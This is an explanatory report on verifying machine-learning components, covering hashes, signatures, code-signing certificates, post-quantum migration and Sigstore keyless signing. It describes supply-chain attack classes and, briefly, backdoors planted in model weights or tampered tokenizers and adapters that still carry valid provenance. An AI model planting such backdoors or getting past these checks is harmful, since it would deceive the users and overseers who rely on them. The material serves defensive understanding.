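# Verifying that machine-learning components are authentic: signatures, certificates and private registries

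## What it means for a machine-learning component to be authentic

Developers of machine-learning systems write only a small part of what they run. The rest consists of components published by other people: libraries, model files, container images and remote services. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) studied 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Including the packages that those depend on, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, holds more than two million of them, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

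No team can read all of that before running it. Signatures and certificates partly substitute for that reading by letting a user check who published a component and whether anyone has changed it since. A private registry, a server on which an organisation keeps its own packages and copies of selected public ones, limits what staff and machines can install. How much either measure helps depends on what arrives during an installation, so it is useful to follow one through.

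### From an install command to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a small open language model on a company server. The first command in vLLM's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to a widely used program for serving models, is `uv pip install vllm`. The installer, uv, looks up the name "vllm" on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. (A registry is a server that stores packages or models under names and versions.) It downloads vLLM, the packages vLLM needs, and any packages those need in turn. For AMD graphics processors, the guide adds a second package index and recommends uv because uv gives the extra index priority over the default one. A setting therefore determines which server supplies the package with a given name.

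The second command is `vllm serve Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct`. The last part is an account name and a model name on Hugging Face, from which vLLM downloads models by default. The download is a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers learned in training. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that big models are split into several files, with an index that maps each parameter to its file. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary for cutting text into the units that the model processes, and usually a chat template, which puts each message into the model's format. If the publisher has included a file of recommended generation settings, vLLM uses these instead of its own defaults. Some repositories also contain Python code, which Hugging Face's loading library runs if the user sets the `trust_remote_code`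 option.

The small files matter as much as the large ones. A tokenizer can change how a model splits up dangerous strings, and an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded on top of a model, can change the model's behaviour without changing the original weights (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The developer could download a container image instead of installing packages one by one. A container image is an archive that holds a program with the libraries and system files it needs. vLLM's *Deploying with Docker* names one on Docker Hub, a public registry of these images, under the label "latest". The publisher can move that label to a newer image at any time, so the same command may fetch different files later. Cesarano and Monperrus add that an image often combines several older images and packages from several sources, with no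 single list of its contents.

The last kind of component, a model used through a remote service, involves no download. vLLM's server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so a developer can switch a program between the two by changing an address and an access key. The customer of a remote service sends and receives text but never holds the model, and the provider can replace the model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark that asked GPT-4 to identify prime numbers, on which the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

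### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The US standards agency NIST defines a hash function as one that turns input of any length into output of a fixed length. It must also be infeasible to compute an input that gives a chosen output, or to find two different inputs that give the same output. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Changing one bit of the input to make it "Hello" gives a hash that begins 185f8db3.

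Many download pages print a file's hash, called a checksum, beside the file so that users can check their copy against it. Suppose an intruder gets into the web server and replaces a model file with a malicious one. The hash function is public, so the intruder can also compute the malicious file's hash and paste it over the old one. A careful visitor who downloads the file and computes its hash will find that it matches the one on the page, because the intruder supplied both.

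In *Verification of Downloaded Software* (2001), CERT/CC, the computer-emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that an intruder could replace both a file and its checksum, and advised users to compare checksums from several sources. Yet *Towards usable checksums* (2018) reports that many of the twenty popular download sites surveyed kept the checksum on the same server or domain as the file. A checksum is useful when it reaches the user by a route that the intruder does not control. For example, a hash that a team recorded last month will expose a file that someone swapped last week, although it does not show who made the file.

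A signature adds that clue. The publisher first creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. To sign a file m, the publisher hashes it and combines the hash with the secret key:

s = Sign(secret key, H(m))

Anyone with the file, the signature s and the public key can then run a second function, Verify, which accepts if the secret key produced s for exactly this file and otherwise rejects. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a properly implemented signature provides evidence of origin, evidence that the data is intact, and "non-repudiation", meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. The intruder from the example can still replace the file, but cannot make a signature that Verify will accept with the publisher's public key. Christian Rebischke used this argument on the linux-audit mailing list (2017) to ask for signed releases,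 since people who package software for Linux distributions would already have the author's public key.

If users take the public key from the same web page as the file, an intruder can replace the file, the signature and the key together, and the signature gives no protection. A certificate addresses this problem. It is a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain owner, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation whose own key users already trust. NIST's *public key certificate* describes the result as a binding between key and owner. The owner may be a person, a company, a web domain or, in newer systems, an automated build job.

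### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and safety

People often call a component "verified" without saying what anyone verified. Four properties need separate names.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since its creation, a definition that the Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Integrity* (2025) takes from NIST. Integrity applies to a particular set of bytes, and the choice of set matters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a model's weights untouched, pairs them with a modified wrapper and metadata, and re-uploads the bundle as if it were the official release. A user who checked only the weights would not detect these changes.

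NIST's *authenticity* defines the term as meaning that data came from its purported source. Authenticity is always relative to a claimed identity. In an example from PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, a package called sampleproject carries an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact, from the code repository pypa/sampleproject. The attestation proves that whoever signed the file had access to that identity at the time of the build, and that the file has not been modified since. An intruder may also have had that access. PyPI leaves users to decide whether to trust pypa/sampleproject.

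In *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, Kalu and Davis (2025) consider whether users need signatures when a registry already authenticates its publishers. They concede that signing can be redundant for a direct download from a well-secured registry. But companies fetch packages through mirrors and caching proxies, or carry them on a disk to machines with no network connection. The registry's controls do not cover those copies, while a signature stays with them. This is a position paper, based on an analysis of who has to trust whom and not on measurements of how often copies go wrong, but the distinction is sound because a registry can authenticate a file only at the moment it delivers it.

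Provenance is the record of how an artifact was made: its source repository, the exact version of the code, and the automated job that built it. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes two kinds of statement that PyPI accepts. A publish attestation identifies the account or build job that uploaded a release, while a provenance attestation links the release to its source code and the system that built it.

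An outsider can sometimes test such a record for ordinary software by rebuilding the program from the same source and comparing the hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this fails for trained models. Graphics processors schedule their work in varying order, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms, so two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. The hash of a model file therefore identifies the file but gives no evidence of how the model was trained. An attacker who controls the training machines could plant a backdoor and still issue a valid record. As a partial remedy, Cesarano and Monperrus propose that outsiders recompute the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and the conversion of weights to lower precision, and rely on a signed record only for the training itself.

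Safety concerns what a component does when it runs, which can start earlier than many users expect. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes how npm, the registry and installer for JavaScript packages, runs a package's installation scripts with the user's full rights before the developer has called any of its code. Some model files can also run code as soon as a program loads them. PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, traditionally stored weights in Python's pickle format, which allows this; Hugging Face's library prefers a newer format, safetensors, when a repository offers it. A model that loads harmlessly can still behave badly because of its weights alone, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them.

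The documentation of ONNX, a format for exchanging models between programs, lists what a user learns from verifying one of its releases: the file is unmodified, the project's own automated system built and published it, the publisher is the repository onnx/onnx, and the signature appears in a public log. These checks establish integrity, authenticity and part of provenance, but not safety. Conversely, a stranger's honest copy of a popular model may be safe to run and still fail every test of authenticity.

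### Five classes of attack

Attackers have several ways to get a false or harmful component accepted:

- Tampering on the way: someone changes an artifact after its publisher has released it, whether on the network, at the registry, on a mirror or on the user's own disk.
- An impostor name: an attacker publishes a component under a name that a person or an installer takes for the one they wanted.
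- Stolen publishing credentials: an attacker obtains a maintainer's password or upload token and releases a version through the real account.
- A hijacked build workflow: an attacker interferes with the automated job that builds and publishes releases, so that the project's own machinery turns out the malicious artifact.
- A malicious or deceived author: someone with rightful control of a project puts harmful content into a release, on purpose or because another person has tricked them into approving it.

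These five condense a longer list, lettered A to I, in *Threats & mitigations* from SLSA, an industry framework for grading how well projects protect their builds. SLSA treats a break-in at the source repository as a separate threat. This section groups it with the hijacked workflow because in both cases the project's own systems release something its maintainers did not write.

Impostor names take many forms. Typosquatting relies on a misspelling. In dependency confusion, the attacker takes the name of a company's internal package, registers it on a public registry, and waits for a badly configured installer to fetch the public package instead. According to SLSA (2024), both attacks work because many package managers identify a package by its name alone. Neupane and colleagues, cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, sorted 1,232 documented cases of name confusion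 into 13 mechanisms.

An attacker can tamper with a model file before, during or after its download. *Sentry* (2025), a design for checking models as they load into a graphics processor, assumes that an attacker may alter a model between publisher and hub, inside the hub, between hub and user, or on the user's storage. One class of attack can also lead to another. A malicious package can copy upload tokens from the machine that installs it, and the attacker then uses those tokens to publish more malicious packages.

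The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) divides supply-chain threats more finely, into 22 types. Seven of these concern file formats and include hidden executables and tampered templates. They describe where harmful content can sit inside a file, whereas the five classes describe how the file gets accepted.

### What counts as evidence that a check works

Theory gives the firmest answers about authenticity, but only to narrow questions. Cryptographers can show that forging a signature without the secret key is as hard as a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in reasonable time. Such a proof does not cover a stolen key, a program that skips the check, or a policy that is too permissive. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites an example of a permissive policy from in-toto, a format for describing the steps of a build.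 Each list of rules about permitted files ends with an implicit "allow everything", so a policy author who forgets to add "disallow everything" leaves room for extra files, even if every signature is valid.

In a field experiment, researchers carry out a harmless version of an attack on real systems. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* mentions a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them. Such an experiment shows whether an attack is possible in practice, which no proof could. It doesn't show how often criminals use the attack, or whether it remains possible after the operators have read the results.

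Researchers collect data from whole registries and count, for instance, how many releases carry signatures or attestations. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) is a recent study of such evidence in package registries. A common mistake is to read a count of signatures as a count of checks, when a signature protects users only if someone verifies it. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) calls what publishers provide the supply side and what installers look at the demand side, and it found little published work on whether coding assistants look at such signals.

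Interviews are probably the only way to learn why a team never turned verification on, or turned it off again, but they cannot establish how common the reason is. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records an industry meeting in September 2024 at which one participant called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and that nobody has tampered with it. This is useful testimony about what practitioners lacked at that date, but it is one person's view.

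Incident reports show what attackers did against defences as people had set them up, mistakes included, but they are a skewed sample. An attack that a check stopped may go unreported, an attack that nobody noticed always does, and the organisation that writes the report often has a reputation to protect. Even a large collection, such as the 94 incidents that Ladisa and colleagues linked to their catalogue of 107 attack vectors, cannot show how often a defence fails, because nobody knows how many attacks that defence faced.

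A replay checks whether a given rule would have refused the malicious release in each of a set of past attacks. This gives the fraction of attacks the rule would have stopped and lets researchers compare rules on the same cases. The incident record is skewed, so the result is too, and the number of honest releases the rule would have blocked has to be tested separately. A replay also doesn't account for attackers adapting to the rule. If installers start to refuse any release less than a week old, an attacker can write malware that does nothing for the first eight days.

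## What keys and certificates prove

Cryptographers' proofs about signatures concern Sign, Verify and a third function, KeyGen, which creates the secret key sk and the public key pk. With m for the file and H for the hash function, they are:

KeyGen() → (sk, pk)

Sign(sk, H(m)) → s

Verify(pk, m, s) → accept or reject

An honest signature must always pass, so Verify(pk, m, Sign(sk, H(m))) has to return "accept".

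A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, shows how a public key can match a secret key without revealing it. The publisher picks the primes 5 and 11, multiplies them to get 55, and publishes 55 together with the exponent 3. The publisher then computes (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and uses 27 as the secret exponent, because 3 × 27 = 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. Suppose a file's hash is 7. The signature is the remainder of 7^27 after division by 55, which is 28. To check it, a user divides 28^3 by 55 and gets the remainder 7, which matches the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 9, the signature still gives 7, and the check fails.

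To sign the altered file, an attacker needs the exponent 27, and the known way to compute it starts from the two primes. Anyone can factor 55. Real RSA keys of 3,072 bits have more than 900 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers of that length. (Real implementations also pad the hash before they sign it.)

Users rely on signatures being unforgeable, a property that cryptographers define as a game. The attacker receives pk and can have the publisher sign any number of files. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any file that the publisher never signed, even a useless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. Someone who has only collected a project's past releases has much less power than the attacker in this game.

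### Three assumptions

Unforgeability protects a user only under three assumptions. The first is that the hash function resists collisions. The publisher signs a file's hash, so if an attacker finds a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, the publisher's signature on the first is also valid for the second. The makers of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, used a collision in the old hash function MD5 to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft.

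The second assumption is that the secret key stays secret, because Verify returns the same result whether the publisher or a thief made the signature.

The third condition is that the verifier holds the right public key, and it is the hardest to satisfy. None of the three functions uses a name, so if an attacker labels a new key "Qwen release key" and signs a malicious model with it, Verify will accept the signature under that key. Signatures reduce the problem of authenticating every release to authenticating one key, but the mathematics cannot show whose key it is. Engineers can replace a weak hash function and protect secret keys in hardware, but to connect a key to a publisher, somebody has to establish facts about people and companies for each new publisher.

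### How users find the right key

The oldest way to confirm who owns a key is to exchange keys by hand. Two people meet, or speak by telephone, and compare the fingerprints of their keys. This is very secure for a handful of partners, but it would be unworkable for the thousands of packages used by the projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied.

Linux distributions make the method workable by putting one organisation between developers and users. The installation disk carries the distribution's public keys. Debian, as Kalu and Davis describe, signs the metadata of its package repository, and because that metadata leads to a hash for every package, a few keys are enough to authenticate the whole collection. Debian's maintainers therefore have to vouch for everything in it. PyPI accepts uploads from strangers, so it can't offer the same assurance.

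PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, is designed to work without a central authority. Users sign each other's keys, and these signatures form a "web of trust". Suppose Ana has checked Ben's key in person and trusts him to vouch for other people's keys. If Ben has signed Chen's key, Ana's program will accept it. By default, GnuPG, the common free version of PGP, accepts a key signed by one person whom the user fully trusts to vouch for keys, or by three whom the user partly trusts, as long as the chain of signatures is no more than five steps long.

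The web of trust works in communities whose members meet, such as Debian's developers. Most people who install a Python package know nobody who knows its maintainer, so no chain of signatures leads them to the maintainer's key. Ben's signature also attests only that a key belongs to Chen, so Ana can't tell from it whether Chen maintains the package she wants. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in 2023.

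The third answer is the certificate, usually in a format called X.509. The authority checks who the applicant is and then issues:

certificate = (name, pk, permitted uses, start date, end date, Sign(sk of authority, H(all of these)))

Microsoft brought this design to ordinary programs with Authenticode, which it announced in June 1996 alongside Internet Explorer 3.0, according to Kalu and Davis. Users do not need to know the publisher because they rely on a list of trusted authorities that comes with the operating system. However, an authority on the list can usually certify any name, so one careless or compromised authority endangers the users of every publisher, including publishers that have never dealt with it.

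### Checking a code-signing certificate

To check a signed file, a program hashes it and runs Verify with the public key in the publisher's certificate. If Verify succeeds, the program then checks the certificate.

1. It follows the chain. An authority rarely signs with its most valuable key. Instead, as Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains for websites, an intermediate certificate signs the publisher's certificate, and a root certificate signs the intermediate. The program checks each signature in turn until it reaches a root that it already trusts.
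2. It reads the name. The certificate may say "Example Models Ltd", but the program can't tell whether that is the company the user had in mind. Somebody has to compare the name with an expected one, either a person looking at a dialog box or a rule that an administrator has written.
3. It checks the permitted use. The certificate must list code signing, so that nobody can sign programs with a certificate issued for a website.
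4. It compares the start and end dates with the time of signing, if it can establish that time, and otherwise with today's date.
5. It looks for a revocation. Authorities publish lists of certificates that they have withdrawn, each with a date. Many programs carry on if they can't reach the list, so an attacker who can block the connection may be able to hide a revocation.
6. It looks for a timestamp. When the publisher signs, it can send the hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs both. This proves that the signature existed by that time. The program must check the timestamp's own certificate chain too.

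The program checks the certificate against the time in the timestamp or, if there is no timestamp, the current time. It accepts the certificate if that time falls between the certificate's start and end dates and before any revocation date.

Suppose a company signs a release on 15 June 2025 with a certificate that expires on 10 December 2025. A customer checks the release on 20 February 2026. Later, the certificate authority learns that someone stole the key in spring 2025. It revokes the certificate, effective 1 May 2025, and the customer checks the release again.

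| Timestamp | Revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Reject: the certificate has expired |
| 15 June 2025 | None | Accept: the certificate was valid in June |
| 15 June 2025 | From 1 May 2025 | Reject: the signature is later than the revocation date |
| 15 June 2025 | From 1 July 2025 | Accept |

A timestamp keeps the signature on a good release valid after the certificate expires, so the customer can continue to use the release. Revoking the certificate from 1 May causes the check to reject the company's legitimate June release along with anything the thief signed that month, because the check cannot distinguish between them. Releases that the company timestamped in April remain valid.

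The last row of the table shows the dangerous error, a revocation date set too late. If the authority guesses that the theft took place in July when it took place in May, malware signed in June keeps a valid signature even though the certificate is on the revocation list. An earlier date protects users but invalidates the signatures on more of the company's real products, so the company has a reason to argue for a later one. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 study of revocation on Windows by Kim and colleagues, found that authorities had set wrong dates that left signed malware valid after revocation.

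### How criminals obtain valid signatures

Theft of signing keys became widely known in 2010, when analysts found that the Stuxnet worm installed drivers signed with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş, 2017) measured the problem more broadly and identified 325 pieces of Windows malware that carried signatures. In 136 of them, somebody had copied the signature from a legitimate program, so it didn't match the file. A proper check rejects such a signature, but the copied signatures helped some malware get past antivirus products that ran the check incorrectly.

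The other 189 malware samples had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of these. Windows would continue to accept timestamped malware signed with the remaining 84, even after those certificates expired. The researchers inferred that in most cases the criminals had obtained a legitimate publisher's key. Others had obtained a certificate from an authority by posing as a real company or setting up a shell company.

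In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák and colleagues followed four sellers of code-signing certificates on underground markets and matched what they sold to recent malware. They concluded that by 2017 buying a certificate from such a seller had become more common than stealing one or applying to an authority directly. Part of the demand came from SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns users about unfamiliar programs. This study and the previous one both began with malware that had already been caught, so they show how criminals get certificates but not what share of all signed programs is malicious.

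Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep code-signing keys in secure hardware. This makes it harder to copy a key off a developer's disk, but it doesn't stop an applicant from obtaining a certificate by lying. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that it had revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group it calls Vanilla Tempest had used to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers. The group had used Microsoft's own signing service and three commercial certificate authorities.

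Certificate authorities' keys can be stolen too. A notice accompanying Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) concerns a security researcher's report that the private keys of eight intermediate authorities of eMudhra, an Indian issuer, had been compromised. Someone who steals an intermediate authority's key can issue new certificates without having to deceive anyone about a company's identity.

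### Shorter certificates

The rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and companies whose software relies on certificates. Its *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of these certificates from 39 months to 460 days, or about 15 months, starting 1 March 2026. Microsoft proposed the change and cast the only vote among the software makers. Seven issuers voted for it and two abstained.

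Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate management, gives the usual argument for the cut in certificate lifetimes, which is that a stolen key stays trusted until its certificate expires unless someone notices the theft and revokes the certificate. If thefts are spread evenly over a certificate's life, the cut reduces the average time between theft and expiry from about 19 months to less than eight.

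A short certificate lifetime protects only against new signatures. If a thief signs and timestamps a malicious file before the certificate expires, the signature remains valid afterward, as in the second row of the table, unless the certificate is revoked. Short lifetimes also don't deter people who can get another certificate when they need one. Vanilla Tempest used Microsoft's signing service, which issues certificates that last only three days.

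### Post-quantum signatures

Nearly all software signatures use either RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme such as P-256, P-384 or Ed25519. A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute the secret key from the public key in any of these schemes. In August 2024 NIST completed two standards for signatures meant to withstand such a computer. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce larger signatures. The strongest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. The extra size is a burden for a web connection but hardly matters for a model file of several gigabytes.

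Code-signing authorities have been slow to adopt post-quantum algorithms. In June 2025 a ballot on them was ready except that Microsoft said it could not yet support the change, according to CA/Browser Forum's *2025-06-26 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025). The topic was still on the group's agenda on 11 December 2025. The next ballot listed in CA/Browser Forum's *Posts by tag Code Signing*, from June 2026, was about a mandatory policy identifier.

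Governments had set deadlines several years ahead for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gave US agencies until the end of 2030 to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible. Under the Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy*, US military systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the same date and use it a year later.

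These timetables were based on the assumption that the danger would come from quantum computers. During 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses that can be exploited without a quantum computer. In the first notable result on signatures, in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover secret keys of HAWK-256 in under four hours on a 96-core server, as SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports. No product was at risk, because HAWK is a candidate for a future standard and HAWK-256 is a small version that its designers set as a challenge.

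On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the basis of ML-DSA. One describes an improved attack on ML-DSA using a quantum computer. Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would still take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice schemes.

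The third announcement matters much more. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its release, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency mentioned discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. Both had planned to migrate their own systems in several years' time and now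 plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

The NSA told operators to look out for Ed25519's family and for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but it still tolerates P-384 and RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He regards RSA and P-384 as a possible stopgap and ML-DSA as sound.

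Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that the agency's list points to a new attack, because its earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm per family, so leaving Ed25519 out does not amount to calling it insecure.

Events since then favour Valsorda's reading. On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting website certificates issued by authorities with P-256 keys, but will still accept authorities with P-384 or RSA keys. By Hurst's count, about a quarter of the web's unexpired certificates come from P-256 authorities. A browser maker would be unlikely to force a change of that size in under fifteen weeks just to follow an old list. Still, this evidence is indirect, and Matthew Prince, head of the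 internet company Cloudflare, advises people to assume that the discovery concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Prince says he was briefed on it.

Chrome's rule does not cover code signing, but any weakness in 256-bit curves would affect it. Many open-source signing tools use Ed25519 or P-256, including Sigstore, the system behind PyPI's attestations. If these curves are weak, an attacker who knows the method could work out a publisher's secret key from the public one without breaking into anything. The second assumption would then fail for every publisher using those curves, and revoking certificates one at a time would not fix this. Old signatures would also become harder to trust, because an attacker who could forge a timestamp authority's signature could backdate new malware to before the weakness was known.

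Hash functions appear to be unaffected. None of the results published in 2026 weakens SHA-256, and the algorithms that the NSA singled out are all for key exchange or signing. Hashes a team has already recorded therefore remain useful, even for models whose signatures it can no longer trust.

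## Signing by an automated build, with public logs

Few open-source maintainers sign their releases well with a key of their own. A volunteer has to keep the key secret for years, across several laptops, and publish the public half where users will find it. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), the proposal behind PyPI's current system, reports that only a tiny percentage of uploads carried a PGP signature, and that an investigation could not match most of those signatures to a public key or otherwise verify them. PyPI could not check them on upload either, because it had no way to know which key belonged to which project. *Why Johnny Signs with Sigstore* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) notes that adoption of signing remains limited even though regulators and industry groups recommend it, and that earlier research identified signing tools as a major reason.

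Keyless signing replaces the long-lived key with one that exists only for the moment of signing. The best-known implementation is Sigstore, a free public service backed by the Open Source Security Foundation. *Sigstore*, the 2022 paper that proposed the system, describes three mechanisms: developers prove who they are by logging in to an existing account, they sign with throwaway keys, and public logs record the identities and signatures. Users then need to know which account or automated job should have signed a release, but they no longer have to find its key.

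### How a build workflow signs a release

Suppose a project called example-ai/fastload publishes a Python library for loading model files. Its code is on GitHub, and a workflow defined in release.yml runs on GitHub's machines to build and publish each version. The workflow starts when a maintainer marks the code as version 2.1.0. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes what happens next.

1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement, with GitHub's signature, that names the repository, the workflow file, the commit and the version tag. Its format, OpenID Connect (OIDC), is also the basis of "Log in with Google" buttons.
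2. The signing program creates a key pair in memory.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that binds the public key to the workflow's identity. It also enters the certificate in a public log, and the log's signed receipt becomes part of the certificate.
4. The program signs the artifact with the secret key.
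5. The program sends the artifact's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor adds them and returns a signed note of the time.
6. The program discards the secret key, which it never wrote to disk or sent to Sigstore.

The project then publishes the signature, the certificate and Rekor's receipt beside the artifact. A person can also sign an artifact this way by logging in through a browser, and the certificate then usually contains an email address.

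Someone who steals the throwaway key an hour later can do almost nothing with it, because its certificate has expired and Rekor would record the true time of any new signature. Rekor's receipt serves the same purpose as the timestamp in ordinary code signing.

According to Sigstore's *Security model*, short-lived certificates were meant to make revocation unnecessary. This works for leaked keys, but not if an intruder takes over the workflow and signs malware while the certificate is valid. That signature stays valid indefinitely. There is no list of revoked certificates, so users need another way to refuse the release, such as a blocklist of known bad artifacts.

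### What the verifier has to supply

A user who downloads fastload 2.1.0 repeats much of this in reverse.

1. The user's program obtains the public keys of Fulcio and the logs. It gets them through The Update Framework, a system for distributing keys and files securely. Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's root keys, and any change to the trusted keys needs three of the five.
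2. It checks that Fulcio signed the certificate and that the certificate is in the public log.
3. It compares the identity in the certificate with the expected one: a token from GitHub, for the workflow release.yml in the repository example-ai/fastload.
4. It verifies the signature on the artifact with the public key in the certificate.
5. It checks that Rekor holds the entry, and that the recorded time falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

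The user, or a policy written for them, must specify which identity to expect. Software can do the rest of the verification automatically, but without an expected identity the other checks are almost worthless. Anyone can open a free GitHub account, copy fastload, add malicious code and have a workflow sign the result. The certificate is genuine, the signature matches and the log entry exists, but the certificate names the attacker's repository. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, therefore requires the user to state an identity and an identity provider when verifying a keyless signature. It also accepts patterns, so a careless user can defeat the check with one that matches every identity.

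Users still have to find the right identity, but this is easier than finding the right key. A repository name is readable, it usually stays the same between releases, and many users already know it from the project's website. They can still get it wrong, especially if they copy it from a page that an attacker controls.

According to Sigstore, even when the identity is correct, a successful check shows only that someone logged in with that identity at a particular time and signed the file.

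### How the log proves that an entry exists

Rekor has millions of entries, and a user should not have to download them all to check one. Both of Sigstore's logs therefore use a Merkle tree, in which a single hash represents the whole list.

A log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, first hashes each entry to get h0 to h7. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get h01, h23, h45 and h67. It does the same with those four to get h0123 and h4567, then hashes these two together to get the root, which it signs.

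Suppose fastload's signature is entry 5. The user's program can compute h5 from the entry itself. The log supplies three more hashes, h4, h67 and h0123, and the program computes:

h45 = H(h4, h5)

h4567 = H(h45, h67)

root = H(h0123, h4567)

If the result equals the signed root, entry 5 is in the log. Someone would have to find a SHA-256 collision to pass off a different entry with this root.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log with a million entries therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes, since 2^20 = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, whereas the full list of a million hashes would take up 32 megabytes. Rekor had six million entries when the Sigstore project announced the paper's publication in 2022, so a proof needed 23 hashes.

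A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. The log's operator therefore can't delete or edit an entry without being detected if anyone has kept an earlier root. The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one only to a victim. To catch this, independent monitors compare the roots they have received. PEP 740's format can also include signatures from "witnesses", outside parties who confirm which root they saw.

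### What the log can detect

The log makes it hard to misuse an identity in secret. If an attacker tricks Fulcio into issuing a certificate for fastload's workflow, a careful verifier will reject it unless it appears in the log, where fastload's maintainers can find it.

Fulcio does not monitor the log for its users, so someone else must. Sigstore also warns that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no outsider monitors them. The project offers a free tool, rekor-monitor, that searches the log for an identity's entries. According to its documentation, the tool matches only exact text, which suits one email address or one workflow but not all the repositories of a large organisation.

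Detection also comes too late for some users. Someone who installs a malicious release five minutes after it was signed will see every check succeed, however alert the maintainers are. If the attacker used the project's real workflow, the log entry looks like any other, and a maintainer can recognise it only by noticing that nobody on the project meant to make the release.

Sigstore's *Threat Model* works through what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system. The most important cases are these:

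| The attacker controls | Consequence | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| One login account | Signs anything as that account | The account's owner, from the logs |
| An identity provider, such as GitHub | Signs as any of its users or workflows | The owners of those identities |
| Fulcio | Issues certificates for any identity at any provider | The owners of those identities |
| Rekor | Gives false times, so that expired certificates look valid, or denies that entries exist | Independent monitors |
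| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonates Fulcio and both logs | Monitors, perhaps |

If an attacker compromises Fulcio, the holders of the root keys can withdraw trust from it and appoint a replacement. Nobody can do this for the root keys themselves, so if an attacker takes them, Sigstore's administrators would need to regain control of them before they could recover.

### Trusted publishing

Sigstore's signature is for users to check. The workflow must also prove to the registry that it is allowed to upload a release. Projects used to do this with an upload token, a kind of password that they stored in GitHub's settings. Anyone who copied the token could publish from any computer until the maintainers cancelled it.

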